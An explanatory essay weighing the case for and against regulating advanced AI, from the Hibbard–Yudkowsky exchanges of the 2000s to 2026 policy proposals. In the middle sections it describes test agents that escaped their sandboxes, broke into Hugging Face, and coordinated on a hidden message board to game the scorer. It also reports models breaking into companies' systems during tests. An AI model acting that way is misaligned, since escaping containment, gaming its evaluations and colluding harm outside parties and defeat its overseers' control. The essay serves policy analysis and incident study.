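# Regulating advanced AI: the case for, the case against, and whether a public movement can sustain it

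## The proposal to regulate intelligent machines with a public movement behind the rules

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is software able to do much of the mental work that people do. Governments must choose whether to ban it, leave its builders alone, or let them build it under binding rules. A small number of people were already debating these options in the early 2000s, long before most voters had used such a system. Between 2003 and 2006, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued that governments should allow intelligent machines but regulate them, and that regulation would work only with the support of a public movement like those for the environment and consumer safety.

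In this argument, regulation means binding public rules, backed by penalties, that apply before or during an activity and not only after harm is done, such as a requirement that a factory owner fit a filter before opening. Liability is the duty, enforced by courts, to pay for harm one has caused, such as poisoning the neighbours' well. Prior approval is an especially strict kind of regulation under which nobody may build or sell a product until an authority has accepted evidence that it is safe, as with new medicines.

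"Unregulated" AI normally means AI that has no rules written specifically for it, but other laws still apply. A company that uses a chatbot to defraud its customers can be prosecuted, and a person hurt by a faulty product can sue, whether or not any statute mentions AI.

A common economic reason for regulating is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not included in its price. Smoke from a mill is the textbook case, since neither the mill nor its customers pay for the harm to the neighbours. With AI, much of the worry concerns catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for machines with general, human-level intelligence, sets the threshold at ten million deaths, while each law sets its own in deaths, injuries or damage. The companies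 closest to that risk are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Laws define them by computing power, revenue or both. In the United States, the states can legislate too, but federal law may preempt state law, displacing it either entirely or only where the state rule is weaker.

### Three policies, two of them ruled out

Hibbard worked out much of his position in emails to SL4, a mailing list about the "singularity", the time when machine intelligence would rise rapidly to very high levels. His main opponent there was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to build a "friendly" AI and wanted no government involvement.

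In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an email thread from May 2003, Hibbard (2003) reduced the choice to three policies: prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in 2000; allow it without regulation, which Hibbard took to be the view of SIAI and most of the mailing list; or allow and regulate it. He argued against the first two.

He thought prohibition was politically unlikely and technically impossible. AI would keep creating wealth and relieving people of the need to work, so governments would find it hard to decide when to stop. Outlaws would also find AI easier to build as technology matured, unless the whole world gave up technological progress, which it would not do.

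Hibbard argued that leaving AI unregulated was neither politically realistic nor safe. Films and novels had primed the public to fear intelligent machines, and once such machines began to surprise people, politicians would regulate them, just as they regulate nuclear power. Without regulation, wealthy institutions would have motives to build unsafe AI, and even well-meaning ones might compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons. Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0", but he gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as a strong personal judgement.

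That left regulation, which Hibbard called "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives". This reasoning can show that regulation is better than the other two policies, but not how well it would work, and Hibbard did not claim that rules would guarantee a safe outcome. He answered the charge that officials are too stupid to understand AI designs by noting that government employees had included the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and that designers would in any case have to prove their work safe. He also rejected the objection that rules would slow the law-abiding and let outlaws win, arguing that outlaws would be slowed more because they would have to hide their computers and staff. He was least sure about countries that declined to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem", and he hoped that democracies would continue to spread,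 cooperate and be richer than their rivals.

### Yudkowsky's challenge and the rule Hibbard wrote

In reply, Yudkowsky challenged advocates of AI regulation to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said none had yet done so.

Hibbard answered on 29 May with a rule, though he wrote that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would have to refine it. The rule covered every learning machine that could perform at least N operations per second. By "learning" he meant that the system's responses to inputs change over time. Such a machine had to start out with a single "reinforcement value", human happiness. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour and repeats what earns a reward, and the reinforcement value is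 whatever earns the reward. To make happiness measurable, experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise it in faces, voices and body language.

For N he guessed 10^15, a million billion operations per second. He wanted a number high enough to allow ordinary heavy computing and low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. Owners of large learning systems with a mundane purpose could apply for case-by-case exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the machines. Courts would settle disputes.

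Hibbard devoted more of the message to enforcement than to the rule itself, and offered a strict version and a looser one. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the threshold. The project could pursue several competing designs, with the national academies of science and engineering overseeing the reviews.

To catch everyone else, he proposed regulating chips where they are made, because there are few chip factories and chips are everywhere. Manufacturers would build a monitor into every chip faster than N/M, where M is 1,000 or 10,000. If N is 10^15 operations per second, that means chips faster than 10^12 or 10^11 operations per second. The monitor would detect when somebody had linked enough of these chips to work on a single problem, and the chips would stop working unless they had an inspection certificate.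 He borrowed this mechanism from a copyright-protection scheme that he opposed. Alternatively, the government could ban open sale of the fast chips and confine them to inspected computing centres. Police would cultivate informers, since an ambitious AI project needs many expert staff, and staff take bribes and quarrel. Abroad, treaties would set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

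The looser version kept all this and added licences for private projects. Inspectors would work inside each licensed design team, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied. This is prior approval, though it applies while the machine is still being designed.

This plan is in some tension with the argument that led to it. For private companies the strict version is a prohibition, and Hibbard expected to enforce it with chips, informers and treaties, three days after calling prohibition technically impossible. Certified chips would help enforce a ban about as well as they would help enforce his rule. He could still argue that a ban would be harder to enforce than regulation, which is a weaker claim than impossibility but a more defensible one. Regulation leaves a lawful project running, with enough money to draw talented designers away from illegal ones. *The Ethics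 and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) adds that regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting outlaw technology. His enforcement also had to last only until the singularity, after which safe machines would take over the task. A ban would have to hold indefinitely, against improving technology and without the help of such machines.

Yudkowsky argued, in an objection that Hibbard quoted and answered on 30 May, that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness could satisfy its goal by drugging people or replacing them with quintillions of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to behave well until it was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard thought Yudkowsky misunderstood intelligence. A baby starts with simple rewards such as warmth, milk and smiles, and develops a rich attachment to its mother from them. He expected an intelligent machine to learn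 in a similar way that human happiness goes with family, freedom, food and meaningful work.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky resumed the argument three years later, with smiley faces in place of the mannequins. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found it contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. This objection does not answer the argument Yudkowsky (2006) made in *Two draft papers*. He argued that the machine is its program, and does not interpret that program according to what its programmers intended. At first the machine cannot make the tiny faces, so its trainers never mark them as wrong, and by the time it can make them, it is too late to correct it. The machine could know what people meant and still pursue what its training had rewarded.

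In *Two draft papers* (June 2006), Hibbard repudiated his earlier idea of fixing the recognition of happiness in advance. He kept happiness as the goal but pointed to a 2004 paper in which he had the machine keep relearning how to recognise it. The rule he proposed in May 2003 appears to prescribe fixed recognition, so if Congress had enacted it promptly, he would have wanted it amended within about a year. The real difficulty in Yudkowsky's challenge is that a rule specific enough to enforce commits the government to some theory of what makes AI safe, and in 2003 nobody had a theory that deserved such trust. The licences, the embedded inspectors and the burden of proof are easier to defend because none of them depends on happiness being the right goal, although inspectors would still need some standard to judge by.

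Yudkowsky doubted that inspectors could tell whether a design was safe. Earlier that May, in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) rejected six assumptions that he saw behind Hibbard's politics: that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals; that their power depends on the computing resources devoted to them; that they arrive gradually, with no decisive first one; that giving an AI any chosen morality is easy; that government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe; and that society's interests conflict with the builders' on the remaining choices, so there is something worth voting on. He feared that people would destroy the world by accident because they didn't understand what they were building, and he knew of no guidelines that could protect a researcher who didn't understand enough to have written them. Hibbard feared that powerful organisations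 would get exactly the machine they wanted. An inspector with the authority to refuse a design might help in either case, but only if the inspector could recognise a dangerous one, and the two men disagreed about whether that was possible.

### Why the rules needed a movement

Hibbard would not leave regulation to experts because he feared powerful organisations. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but the dangerous machines would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on a researcher's desktop. Their owners would choose the goals, with corporations seeking profit and governments seeking political and military power. He argued that only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could force these owners to protect everybody else's interests. He compared the rules he wanted with those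 on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

In that argument, government is both the regulator and one of the dangerous owners. A Manhattan Project for AI would put the most powerful machine in the hands of the state, so somebody has to control the state, and Hibbard wanted an organised public to do it. In the message of 29 May he wrote that the institution creating the singularity had to be a democratic government "under the control of an aggressive public movement for safe AI". The police work in his plan would also fail if the police were corrupt or lazy, and he relied on public pressure to prevent that.

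In his 2005 paper, Hibbard wrote that in a democracy the popular will determines policy on issues the public cares about, and special-interest lobbying usually determines it on the rest. This helps explain why he wanted a movement even though he had also said that a frightened public would make unregulated AI politically impossible. Fear might be enough to get a law passed, but whether the law binds the companies it is aimed at, and whether anyone enforces it five years later, depends on who is still paying attention. Hibbard also wanted the movement to find a middle way between a ban and no rules, which fear alone would be unlikely to produce.

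Yudkowsky had no faith in the proposal. He wrote on 29 May that Congress could not understand how little it knew, and that voters' indignation was no substitute for humility before nature. Hibbard (2006) raised the opposite difficulty in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. If SIAI did find a safe design, Hibbard asked, how would anyone enforce it except through government, unless SIAI meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react?

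Hibbard never explained how the movement would come into being. He called for public education, and he expected the politics to be "complex and chaotic", with mass unemployment, universal wealth, easy wars and machine rule competing for attention. His own efforts had little success. Hibbard (2005) recorded in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that the symposium's organisers rejected his paper and offered him a poster instead. The following May, Hibbard (2006) protested in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that a conference on the subject had no speaker in favour of regulating AI. James Hughes (2006), replying under the same title, agreed that the regulatory approach had received too little attention, and added that moderate rules might head off calls for complete prohibition. Hibbard's list of his writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse* includes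 several opinion pieces on AI that newspapers turned down, one of them as late as May 2023. By then he was campaigning mainly for transparency about what AI systems are for and how they work.

### What depended on timing

Much of the proposal depended on Hibbard's 2003 forecast that real machine intelligence was decades away. He thought so because he saw no progress on connecting words to sensory experience, and he believed a machine could not reason about horses without having seen, heard or smelled one. He expected the singularity to come years or decades after the first intelligent machines. He concluded that regulation in 2003 would do more harm than good, and that the public would have time to act when it needed to.

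The first interval lasted about two decades, if it ended with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. People still dispute whether systems like ChatGPT have what Hibbard meant by real intelligence, and he had not expected them to learn mostly from text. But they were surprising enough to set off the political reaction he predicted, and the European Union and several American states have since passed AI laws. His comparison with nuclear power has been less accurate, since an American company still needs no federal licence to train a model. He also hoped that non-democracies would gradually disappear, but they have not, and China is now the main rival of the United States in AI.

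Hibbard was right that the leading systems would come from enormous, visible facilities belonging to wealthy organisations, though in the United States those have been companies and not a government project. But his computing threshold is now too low. He set it about 25 times above the speed of a supercomputer he gave as an example of where machine intelligence was likely to emerge. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022, would now reach it, performing about 10^15 operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI training. He expected chip technology to reach its limit at around 10^12, which a current games console exceeds roughly tenfold. Under his rule as written, small start-ups and university laboratories would need exemptions. He did foresee this general kind of problem, naming a breakthrough in quantum computing, or a program that reached human level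 on only 10^11 operations per second, as events that would upset the plan.

The evidence on the second interval, between intelligent machines and runaway ones, is still incomplete. AI has so far arrived in steps, in public and from several companies at once, which is much closer to Hibbard's picture than to a sudden leap by one project. However, gradual progress up to the point of rapid self-improvement does not refute Yudkowsky, who said in 2003 that systems incapable of it were not the kind he worried about and that he might dismiss disputes over them as ordinary politics. Hibbard wrote in 2005 that if the interval proved short, the public might have no time to settle on a policy before those who controlled the machines also controlled the world. He thought rules could wait for a breakthrough, but he wanted people to start building the movement urgently, while the machines were still decades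 away.

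## The case for regulation that prevents catastrophe and keeps the benefits

Hibbard favored regulation largely because he rejected both a ban and unregulated development. Today's advocates also argue for it directly. They say that even a well-meaning, careful company building advanced AI can profit from a risk that everyone else would pay to avoid, and that neither the courts nor competition will correct this in time.

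If an AI model helps someone break into a hospital's computers or helps a terrorist make a pathogen, the harm is an externality, and the usual remedy is liability. A company that must pay for all the damage it causes has a financial reason to prevent damage whenever prevention costs less than the damage would.

Lawsuits cannot fully compensate victims when the damage exceeds what a company owns, because a court can take no more than that and limited liability protects the shareholders' other property. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026 in favour of federal licensing, traces the problem to limited liability. The owner of a chemical plant carries insurance or posts a bond so that there is money for the victims of an explosion. These arrangements work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody could pay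 for a catastrophe.

### A precaution that the company won't buy

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion does work that has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster costing $20 trillion. The company's size is realistic, since Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) put Anthropic's value, as a leading frontier developer, at about $1.5 trillion on its stock-market debut. The chance and the damage are invented. The company could cut the chance to 0.5% by spending $50 billion a year.

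Society's expected gain is half a percentage point of the damage:

0.005 × $20 trillion = $100 billion a year

That is twice what the precaution costs, so society should want it. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected gain is much smaller:

0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion a year

A company that looks after its shareholders will not spend $50 billion to save $5 billion, so the world misses out on an expected net benefit of $50 billion a year. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay the damages a court would have to award against it.

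The company would buy the precaution without being told to if it cost less than $5 billion, and society would be better off without it if it cost more than $100 billion. A rule is useful for precautions that fall between those figures. An advocate who accepts this arithmetic must also concede that some safety rules would cost more than they are worth.

The result depends partly on the $50 billion being a yearly cost. If a single payment lowered the risk for good, it would pay for itself in ten years, before interest, and a patient company might make it. The result also depends on the limit on what the company can lose, because the precaution would break even only if the company had $10 trillion at stake. Compulsory insurance could in principle make up the shortfall, but no existing insurer could pay $20 trillion either.

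The legal standard matters less than one might expect. Suppose courts made the company pay only if it had been negligent, and counted the precaution as sufficient care. Taking the precaution would then remove all liability and save the company 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which is still only a fifth of the precaution's cost.

The calculation also leaves out conscience and reputation. Founders and employees live in the same world as everyone else, and some of them will give up profit to keep it safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company has given up profit for this reason many times.

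The weakest premise is the 1%, because nobody knows how to measure the yearly chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the chance were 0.01%, halving it would be worth $1 billion to society, and spending $50 billion to do so would be a waste. Whatever the odds, the company would receive only a twentieth of the benefit, because it stands to lose $1 trillion of the $20 trillion. The example is therefore good evidence that such a company will undervalue precautions, but it doesn't show how much a government should make it spend.

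If AI caused human extinction, there would be no victims to sue and no court to hear them, so liability would add nothing to the owners' own wish to stay alive. The loss would also be far greater than the cost of any precaution. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, far below the figure American agencies use, the loss is $8,000 trillion, and cutting the chance of extinction by half a percentage point is worth $40 trillion. Spending $50 billion would make sense even if it lowered that chance by only one in 160,000.

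This is awkward for anyone who wants moderate rules, because no one can estimate a chance that finely, and a sum so large would justify a ban as easily as a safety test. To support such rules but not a ban, they have to believe that careful work can make the risk very small and that the benefits are worth the remaining risk. Amodei (2026) takes this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained, fairly it seems, that Amodei gives no reasons for his claim that AI can be built safely.

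### Competition, and harm that nobody can undo

Suppose the company has a rival that runs the same 1% risk. If only the first company pays for the precaution, the combined chance of disaster falls from about 2% to about 1.5%, but that company has $50 billion a year less than its rival to spend on chips and staff, and may lose its customers to it. If a law makes both companies pay, the combined chance falls to about 1% and neither gains an advantage. A company might therefore sincerely ask a government to require a precaution that it won't take voluntarily.

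In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Even people who distrust him agree on this point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that leaving a few unconstrained companies to race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and asked why such an industry should police itself. Large spending commitments also make it expensive for a company to wait. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly promised at least $518 billion for computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel.

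Amodei also describes a pressure in the other direction, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in his November essay that after a few such conversations, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. That is some evidence that caution can benefit a company, though Amodei runs Anthropic and the account reflects well on it. The pressure also favours practices that job candidates notice, which may not be the ones that prevent disasters. As Mowshowitz pointed out, Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which encourages its rivals to hurry too. Competition does not make caution impossible, since laboratories have sometimes paused work voluntarily, but they can end such pauses whenever they like.

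The last step in the argument is that governments should write safety rules for AI before an accident happens. They often write such rules afterward, which is tolerable when the damage is limited and the manufacturer can recall the product. But a developer cannot recall a model after thieves have copied its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and nobody can recall a pathogen. Legislators are also slow, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

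In September Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, rising as AI became more powerful. This is his own judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. The $1.5 trillion company in the worked example could, at least on paper, pay for damage on that scale, so the threat of a lawsuit should still be some deterrent. The case against relying on liability is strongest for disasters several times larger than the one he described.

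### What happened in 2026

Amodei's forecast was prompted by an incident in July, when agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to have no internet access.

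OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes how the agents got out. They had access to an internal store of software packages, and from 8 July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the public internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of the machines that serve Hugging Face's data sets and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

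Two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation and without payment. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents had already found a general way to cheat within hours, but wrongly believed the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. Some agents recruited others to end their own runs early, which would send information about the scorer back to the group.

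Anthropic had the same problem. In July it reported that its Claude models had broken into three companies' computers during its tests of the models' hacking skills, and in September it disclosed a fourth case, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

These incidents are good evidence for the first step of the argument, because Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences of an OpenAI test it took no part in. They are also evidence that a rule applying only when a model goes on sale would come too late, since the main cause was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

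They are much weaker evidence for the rest. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei says, so OpenAI could easily have paid for the damage and the limit on liability never came into play. The agents were pursuing a test score. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the incident reveals little about those products in ordinary use.

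Predicting a catastrophe from July's break-in therefore requires an inference. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment, meaning the same gap between what the agents do and what their developers want, could do catastrophic harm. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers will improve their models' capabilities faster than their behavior. We can't tell from four or five contained break-ins whether the yearly chance of a $20 trillion disaster is 1% or 0.001%.

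### Were the problems found and fixed without regulation?

An opponent of regulation can reply that the system worked, because the companies found the problem, fixed it and told the public without an AI regulator.

How OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement is the least convincing part of this. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It did not connect the intrusion with its agents until 20 July, after a separate alert. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

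OpenAI had also had earlier chances, which its report sets out in some detail:

- On 26 May, agents used the package store to reach the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and getting online without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
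- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and blocked the flaws they knew about.
- On 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents found another way out the next day.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

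OpenAI's response is a better point for the opponents. Once the company understood what had happened, it stopped the test, and within five days it had halted all training and use of the research model. It then published a long account that embarrassed it, and gave outsiders about 1,300 transcripts to study. No AI regulator made it do so. A regulator might not have caught the problem sooner, either. OpenAI's own staff saw the message board in May and again in June, but the people in charge of responding to incidents were never told what it meant. A government inspector who knew less about the system might also have dismissed it.

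But how much the public learned depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to share. The outside investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had set. Three people spent a total of six days on the premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, which are the things a regulator would most want to know. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since argued for independent investigations that would examine, for example, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would stop it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation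 of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have access as complete as the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, and a law to compel it if companies refused.

Some incidents might have stayed secret. In the spring, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board. Company officials knew for weeks and kept it quiet before it became public, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times. Hugging Face at least had security staff who could notice an intruder. If nobody has to report incidents, outsiders can count only those that a victim detects or a company admits, so a low count doesn't show that few occurred.

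If small accidents always come before large ones, companies and governments can learn from each in turn, and a duty to report incidents might be almost enough. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. Nobody knows if that is right, but the objection that the 2026 problems were fixable is a reason to oppose regulation only if the next problem is fixable too.

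### Rules meant to leave the benefits alone

Advocates of this kind of regulation do not want to slow every use of AI. Amodei opened his September essay by expressing hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and by recalling his father's death from a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On this view, needless delay also causes deaths, so rules have to be narrow enough to let useful work continue.

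The usual way to narrow regulation is to set a threshold. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, both signed a 2023 statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they co-wrote the following year, proposed requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. For exceptionally capable systems, they wanted governments to be ready to license development and to halt it. Like Hibbard, they put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to make the case that their systems were safe.

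OpenAI asked for something similar on 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on the company's behalf for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in the United States, arguing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI wanted Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and reports of serious incidents, but it did not name a bill. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), these duties would fall on the few laboratories able to build frontier models, not on start-ups, small developers or researchers.

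The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic proposed in June. Covered companies would publish a safety plan, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days. Each would also hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. A rating and assignment system would help decide which evaluator each company gets, to stop companies from choosing a lenient one. The thresholds would be based on computing power at first and on measured capabilities later. As methods improve, developers will probably need less computing to build a dangerous model, which was also the weakness of Hibbard's fixed number of operations per second.

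Amodei went further in November with five principles for legislation. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. A government agency or a licensed tester would examine the model, and evaluators would work inside the company with employee-like access. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and govern the pace of frontier AI more generally. Officials could block a model's training or internal use as well as its sale, but they would have to follow a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's summary of the plan.

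Amodei's September essay argues that going slower would give researchers time to study the models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the systems were too weak to show much deception or act coherently. Studying their risks then would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Because laws take time to pass, he also wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

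Companies that want binding rules do not all want the same ones. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint in which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend changes but could not approve or block their release. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, reproduced comments from readers who found it unclear what would happen if a model failed. By September, OpenAI was asking for evaluation "gates" before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The word "gates" suggests that a model could fail to pass, but somebody would need the authority to block its release. In the worked example, if the regulator could only recommend the $50 billion precaution, the company could decline it again.

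A regulator with the power to stop models can also block their benefits if nobody knows what it requires for approval. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, described this happening in the United States. Ball argued that a nominally voluntary testing programme had become a system of prior approval, and that the officials running it had no standard for deciding when a model was safe enough. Ball expected them to refuse every request for a general release until they had one, but still thought the government was right to want something done about catastrophic risk. Advocates therefore have reason to insist on published criteria and an appeals process, both of which a legislature can write into the law.

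Most of these advocates would also keep liability. Amodei wants regulation "in addition to existing product liability rules", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with. Amodei would not let a company escape a lawsuit merely by complying with the new law. In 2025, Ball took a narrower view in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*. He thought it unreasonable to hold a developer liable for everything its customers do with a model, because no company could afford it. But he would hold a developer liable if a model escaped during internal testing and began to scam people online, which is close to what happened at OpenAI a year later.

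Auditors may be the hardest part to get right. Mowshowitz supports mandatory audits but doubts that they will be effective, since a company can satisfy the wording of a risk report while hiding what matters. He says Anthropic has already written one safety document for California's law while working from another, and that the evaluators now inside the laboratories have not received the full access they were promised. Hot Air raises a cruder suspicion, that most qualified evaluators have been funded by Anthropic, its investors or their friends. This suspicion does not refute the economic argument, which is equally sound whoever makes it, but it does matter for the design of the law. If the people able to judge frontier models mostly come from the companies that build them or from groups close to those companies, a government that wants independent judgement will have to pay for its own experts.

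## The case for leaving AI unregulated

Opponents of AI regulation doubt that a government can gain good judgement by hiring better experts. Most accept that developers must obey the general law, but they object to special rules for AI, above all rules that make developers wait for an official's approval. Their reasons are largely independent, so refuting one does little to weaken the others.

### Permission, and the uses of error

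Permissionless innovation is the principle that the law should allow new technology by default and intervene only after someone has shown harm. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has defended it for much of his career. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he describes it as freedom applied to technology. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. Under that principle, a serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved it.

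Part of Thierer's case is about fairness. In the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, he complains that under the precautionary principle, the law treats an invention as guilty until proven innocent. The inventor then has to show that it will never cause harm, which is much harder than showing that it has.

Adam Thierer told a House subcommittee that Congress let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s, with no commission to license each service (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2025). He credited that decision with American leadership in almost every part of computing. But the United States also had rich investors, strong universities and a huge home market, so this one success can't establish how much the policy contributed.

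Thierer, the best-known advocate of permissionless innovation, allows exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, which he wrote with Castillo and Russell, recommended patience unless somebody could make a compelling case for restriction. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes his exception as covering concrete, near-term threats. In his 2025 testimony he wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of frontier models, and he said Congress could give them more authority and money to do so. States would stay out of that work but could still punish harmful uses of AI under their general laws. Anyone who thinks the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a concrete, near-term threat can use his exception to argue for a rule.

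The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave a deeper reason for patience in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compared two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting harm and preventing it. Resilience means learning from errors and recovering in better shape, and he thought it was usually the better strategy. People learn what is dangerous largely by trying things. A government that demands "trial without error", a phrase that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* takes from him, therefore also prevents the learning that would have made the next attempt safer.

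Wildavsky thought safety measures could themselves do harm. For example, a summary of his work at Contemporary Thinkers says that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead manufacturers to replace it with a less understood one. A comparable AI law might drive users from a well-studied model to an obscure one from a country without the law. He also held that "wealthier is healthier", because richer people eat better, live in safer places and see doctors more often. On this view, a costly rule shortens some lives, and he thought it should at least save more people than it kills.

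The case for waiting and fixing errors as they appear is persuasive for most uses of AI. If a tutoring program teaches bad algebra, somebody notices and the developer fixes it. But resilience requires that people survive the error and can undo it. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) acknowledged this in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, writing that where the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". By that test, the case for waiting is weakest for stolen model weights and engineered pathogens.

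### What officials don't know, and whom they end up serving

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a particular workshop, customer or shortage. Much of it is soon out of date, so a central planner can't collect it in time, but prices let people act on it without anyone knowing the whole. An AI regulator would have a similar problem, because it would have to judge systems whose best uses nobody has thought of yet, with rules that age quickly. Hibbard's computing threshold, for example, is now far too low.

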